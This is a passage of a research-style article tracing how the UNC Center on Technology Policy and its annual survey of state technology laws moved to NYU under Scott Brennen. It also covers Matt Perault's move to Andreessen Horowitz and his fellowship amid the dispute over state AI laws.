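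Perault also saw little sign that large companies' investments in AI start-ups harmed competition, according to the summary in ProMarket's *Matt Perault*. He wanted antitrust regulators to worry more about rules that burden small companies. That view suited Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had all made such investments. But in 2019, while at Duke, Perault had already called for regulation that left room for innovation. That was more than two years before the UNC center opened, so its funding is not needed to explain his views.

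## What happened after Perault left

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, had hired Perault by mid-November 2024. The technology news site The Information first reported the hire, and ChainCatcher's *a16z appoints former Facebook policy director Matt Perault* (2024) repeated the report on 15 November. Perault was to be head of AI policy in the firm's Washington office and lead bipartisan work on open-source models and AI start-ups. Neither the original story nor any announcement by the firm has been found.

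Brennen seems to have moved first. In July the UNC center was still a partner in the new AI Political Archive, but by October Brennen's team at NYU was publishing results on labels for AI-generated ads, so he had changed universities at least two weeks before news of Perault's job came out. Perault may still have decided to leave first, since he could have accepted the post, or told colleagues about it, well before November.

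By December, Brennen was director of a Center on Technology Policy at NYU. Hendrix (2025) introduced him as its director on 5 January in *What to Watch on US State Tech Policy in 2025*.

### The center at NYU

Neither university is known to have announced a transfer, and the NYU center's opening date is unknown. The only known account of the move is a sentence in Pluribus News' *Lawmakers passed 200+ tech laws in ’24, report finds* (2024), which says the center was at UNC "until recently". This implies that a single center moved from UNC to NYU, but Brennen's biography at Tech Policy Press presents the two centers as separate employers.

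The difference matters less than it would for a large institute because the UNC center had little to transfer apart from its people, name, projects and donors. It had three listed staff and seems to have had no formal approval from the university. The name, Brennen and the main annual report went to NYU, but it is unclear whether any of the donors' money did.

CSMaP, the NYU partner in the archive, is closely tied to the new center. Pluribus News described them as two centers, but CSMaP publishes the new center's reports on its website, and CSMaP's executive director, Zeve Sanderson, co-wrote the 2024 survey of state laws. Lama Mohammed, who had joined CSMaP as a technology policy fellow, co-wrote the 2025 survey. CSMaP is much larger, with 18 full-time researchers and operations staff according to its *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024). Brennen isn't among the recent recruits named in the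 report, which fits with his running a separate unit.

CSMaP later added AI to its name. In *Introducing the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics*, it explained that a growing share of its studies were no longer mainly about social media. The undated announcement doesn't mention the Center on Technology Policy.

No full staff list for the NYU center has been found. The bylines on its reports suggest who worked on them, but not whom the center employed. Only Brennen and Anna Vinals Musquera are listed as authors on both the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

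Its funding is also unclear. Pluribus News reported that the money came from foundations and the technology industry, but named no donors, whereas the UNC center had named its donors when it opened. CSMaP's funders included Google, the Knight Foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation, which had all supported the UNC center. They may or may not fund Brennen's work.

### Out-of-date biographies

Online biographies are unreliable about who worked where. On 23 December 2024, the web page for the podcast West and Brennen (2024), *New developments in state technology policy*, still listed Brennen as UNC's head of online expression policy. But the host introduced him in the podcast as director of the NYU center, according to the Brookings transcript. Brennen also called North Carolina "my state", so he may not have moved to New York.

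The opposite mistake also occurs, as in the Lawfare author notes that give Perault's later job. A job title on a web page may therefore be older or newer than the text beside it.

### The annual survey of state laws

The best evidence that UNC's work continued at NYU is a yearly report on state technology laws. The series began in December 2022 with *The State of State Platform Regulation*, which *U.S. States Will Dominate Tech Policy This Year and Next* (Perault and Brennen, 2023) drew on for its predictions. A year after the first report, *The State of State Technology Policy* (Brennen and Perault, 2023) widened the subject from platforms to technology in general.

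NYU has published two more reports in the series. Brennen, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) called *The State of State Technology Policy* the third, and Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) called *State Technology Policy Report 2025* the fourth, so they must be counting the two UNC reports as the first and second.

| Year covered | University | Authors | Laws counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | UNC | Brennen and Perault | No comparable total |
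| 2023 | UNC | Brennen and Perault | No comparable total |
| 2024 | NYU | Brennen, Sanderson and three others | 238 in 46 states |
| 2025 | NYU | Brennen, Mohammed and three others | 345 in 48 states, including 159 on AI |

The 2024 report gives the year's total of 238 laws as a 163 percent increase. According to a footnote in CSMaP's summary of the report, the percentage compares only the six categories that the 2023 and 2024 reports share: AI, privacy, child online safety, antitrust, content moderation and taxation. The 238 laws also include two new categories, cryptocurrency and data centers, so dividing 238 by 2.63, which gives about 90, does not produce a reliable total for 2023.

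The error is large. Brennen told Brookings that there were about 57 cryptocurrency bills in 2024. If all of them became laws and none was also counted in another category, removing them leaves 181, and the same division gives about 69 for 2023. Removing the data center laws would lower the figure further. Even an exact figure would cover only six categories, so it wouldn't be a total for 2023.

Accounts also differ on what the 2023 report covered. Brookings' *The state of state tech policy* (2024) lists the report's six topics as broadband access, the right to repair, intellectual property, privacy, child safety and AI. Only the last three match NYU's footnote. The footnote is probably more reliable, since Brennen worked on both reports.

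The 45 percent increase for 2025, from 238 laws to 345, is easier to use because both years' totals cover eight categories. AI's share of the new laws barely changed, although the 2025 report has a finding headed "Everything is AI". Pluribus News reported 107 AI laws for 2024, or 45 percent of that year's total, and the 159 in 2025 made up 46 percent.

Another recurring finding concerns "trifectas", states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. In 2024, 40 of the 50 states were trifectas, and they passed 89 percent of the technology laws. Each trifecta passed about five laws on average, roughly twice the average for the other states.

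The number of laws is also a poor measure of how much they regulate. Brennen told Brookings that the AI laws ranged from Colorado's broad statute to budget bills that set up task forces. In Hendrix's discussion, Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warned that totals for AI bills combine very different proposals. The 2025 report found that states had turned from comprehensive laws to narrower ones, so they could pass a record number of laws while regulating less ambitiously.

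### How the predictions fared

Each report also predicts what states will do next, with mixed results. In January 2023, when five states had comprehensive privacy laws, Brennen and Perault expected more to follow. Nineteen states had them by the end of 2024, though no state added one in 2025. They also expected more Republican-led states to consider laws like those in Texas and Florida, which limit platforms' power to remove posts. But by 2024, with the issue still in the courts, states were largely avoiding general laws on content moderation.

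The 2024 report predicted that legislators would try to copy Colorado's AI law. In 2025 they introduced dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination, but every one failed. Brennen and colleagues called these failures one of the year's most surprising developments. Colorado cut back its own law in 2026.

The center's 2026 report was not yet out on 5 December 2026, which fits the usual timing, since CSMaP posted the previous two on 12 December 2024 and 11 December 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. There were 14 new laws on companion chatbots, an area the 2025 report had expected to be busy.

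Brennen thought federal pressure might explain the drop in the number of states. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Brennen looked for signs that the threat had worked, but found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake. Some legislatures, including California's, were also still in session, so the number could still rise.

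Some of the NYU center's other work has moved further from its UNC origins. CSMaP's page on Brennen lists a 2025 article on how public utility commissions, which regulate electricity companies, are becoming regulators of AI. Other articles are closer to what he and Perault did at UNC. One argued that foreign influence on TikTok would remain a threat even under a non-Chinese owner, so independent researchers needed access to its data.

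### Perault's fellowship and the dispute over state AI laws

Perault is still affiliated with the NYU center. Lawfare and George Mason University's National Security Institute list him as a senior fellow there, and a16z lists him as a fellow. None of the three biographies describes his work for the center or indicates whether the center pays him. He also cofounded the North Carolina Institute of Technology Policy and sits on its board.

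The fellowship is awkward because Perault's main job is to oversee Andreessen Horowitz's AI policy strategy and help the companies it has invested in deal with AI regulation. Those companies have a stake in the kind of laws the NYU center tracks and assesses.

The firm presents itself as a defender of "Little Tech", meaning start-ups. In the podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (2025), Perault and Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist in Washington, argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), top White House officials regularly call the firm before any other outsider when they consider moves that could affect companies' AI plans.

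Johnston (2026) wrote in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm had successfully pushed for Trump's order against state AI laws. He made the claim in a survey of the firm's most notorious investments for The Midas Project, a group critical of the firm. Bloomberg Law's reporting on the firm's access makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove that the firm was responsible for the order.

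Brennen had taken the other side on an earlier federal proposal, a moratorium on state AI regulation that House Republicans were trying to impose through a budget bill in May 2025. He argued against it in *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*. He accepted that state rules were imperfect, but thought they had protected consumers while the federal government had failed to act. The Senate later rejected the moratorium.

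This is good evidence that Perault's fellowship did not determine Brennen's position on a question that matters greatly to the firm. It doesn't show whether the link affects the center in less visible ways, such as its choice of subjects.

Perault's and Brennen's views still have something in common. At UNC they had recommended laws against electoral harms regardless of the technology involved, which is close to the firm's case for regulating uses. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* also described the firm as advocating policies that support experimentation, the main theme of their proposals for policy trials.

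But Perault and Brennen wrote their four model bills for state legislatures, and a state can't test a rule that the federal government forbids it to make. A bill offering AI companies temporary relief would probably have survived Trump's order, since it could hardly count as onerous, but a trial of a strict new rule would have been less likely to survive.

### What remains at UNC

The UNC center has no known later director, no known publications after 2024, and no known notice of closure. Of the three people on its staff page, the two who did its policy work had left by the end of that year. The sentence in Pluribus News is better evidence of the center's status than old copies of its website, because it described the center's time at UNC as past by December 2024.

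UNC-Chapel Hill announced on 9 October 2025 that SILS, the school that houses the center, and the School of Data Science and Society would be the founding members of a new school (*University leadership announces development of new school at Carolina*, 2025). It gave the effects of generative AI as a main reason. The university also moved the head of SILS to a post leading its AI strategy and put Diane Kelly, a distinguished professor, in charge of SILS until the merger.

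Stanley Ahalt became dean of the merged school in July 2026, as Egerstedt announced. Information and library science is now one of its divisions, led by Christopher Lee. The school's mission includes creating "systems and policies" that make data and information more trustworthy. That could cover technology policy, but the announcement lists no leadership post for the field.

The merger probably did not end the UNC center, because the university announced the merger about ten months after Pluribus News described the center as having left.
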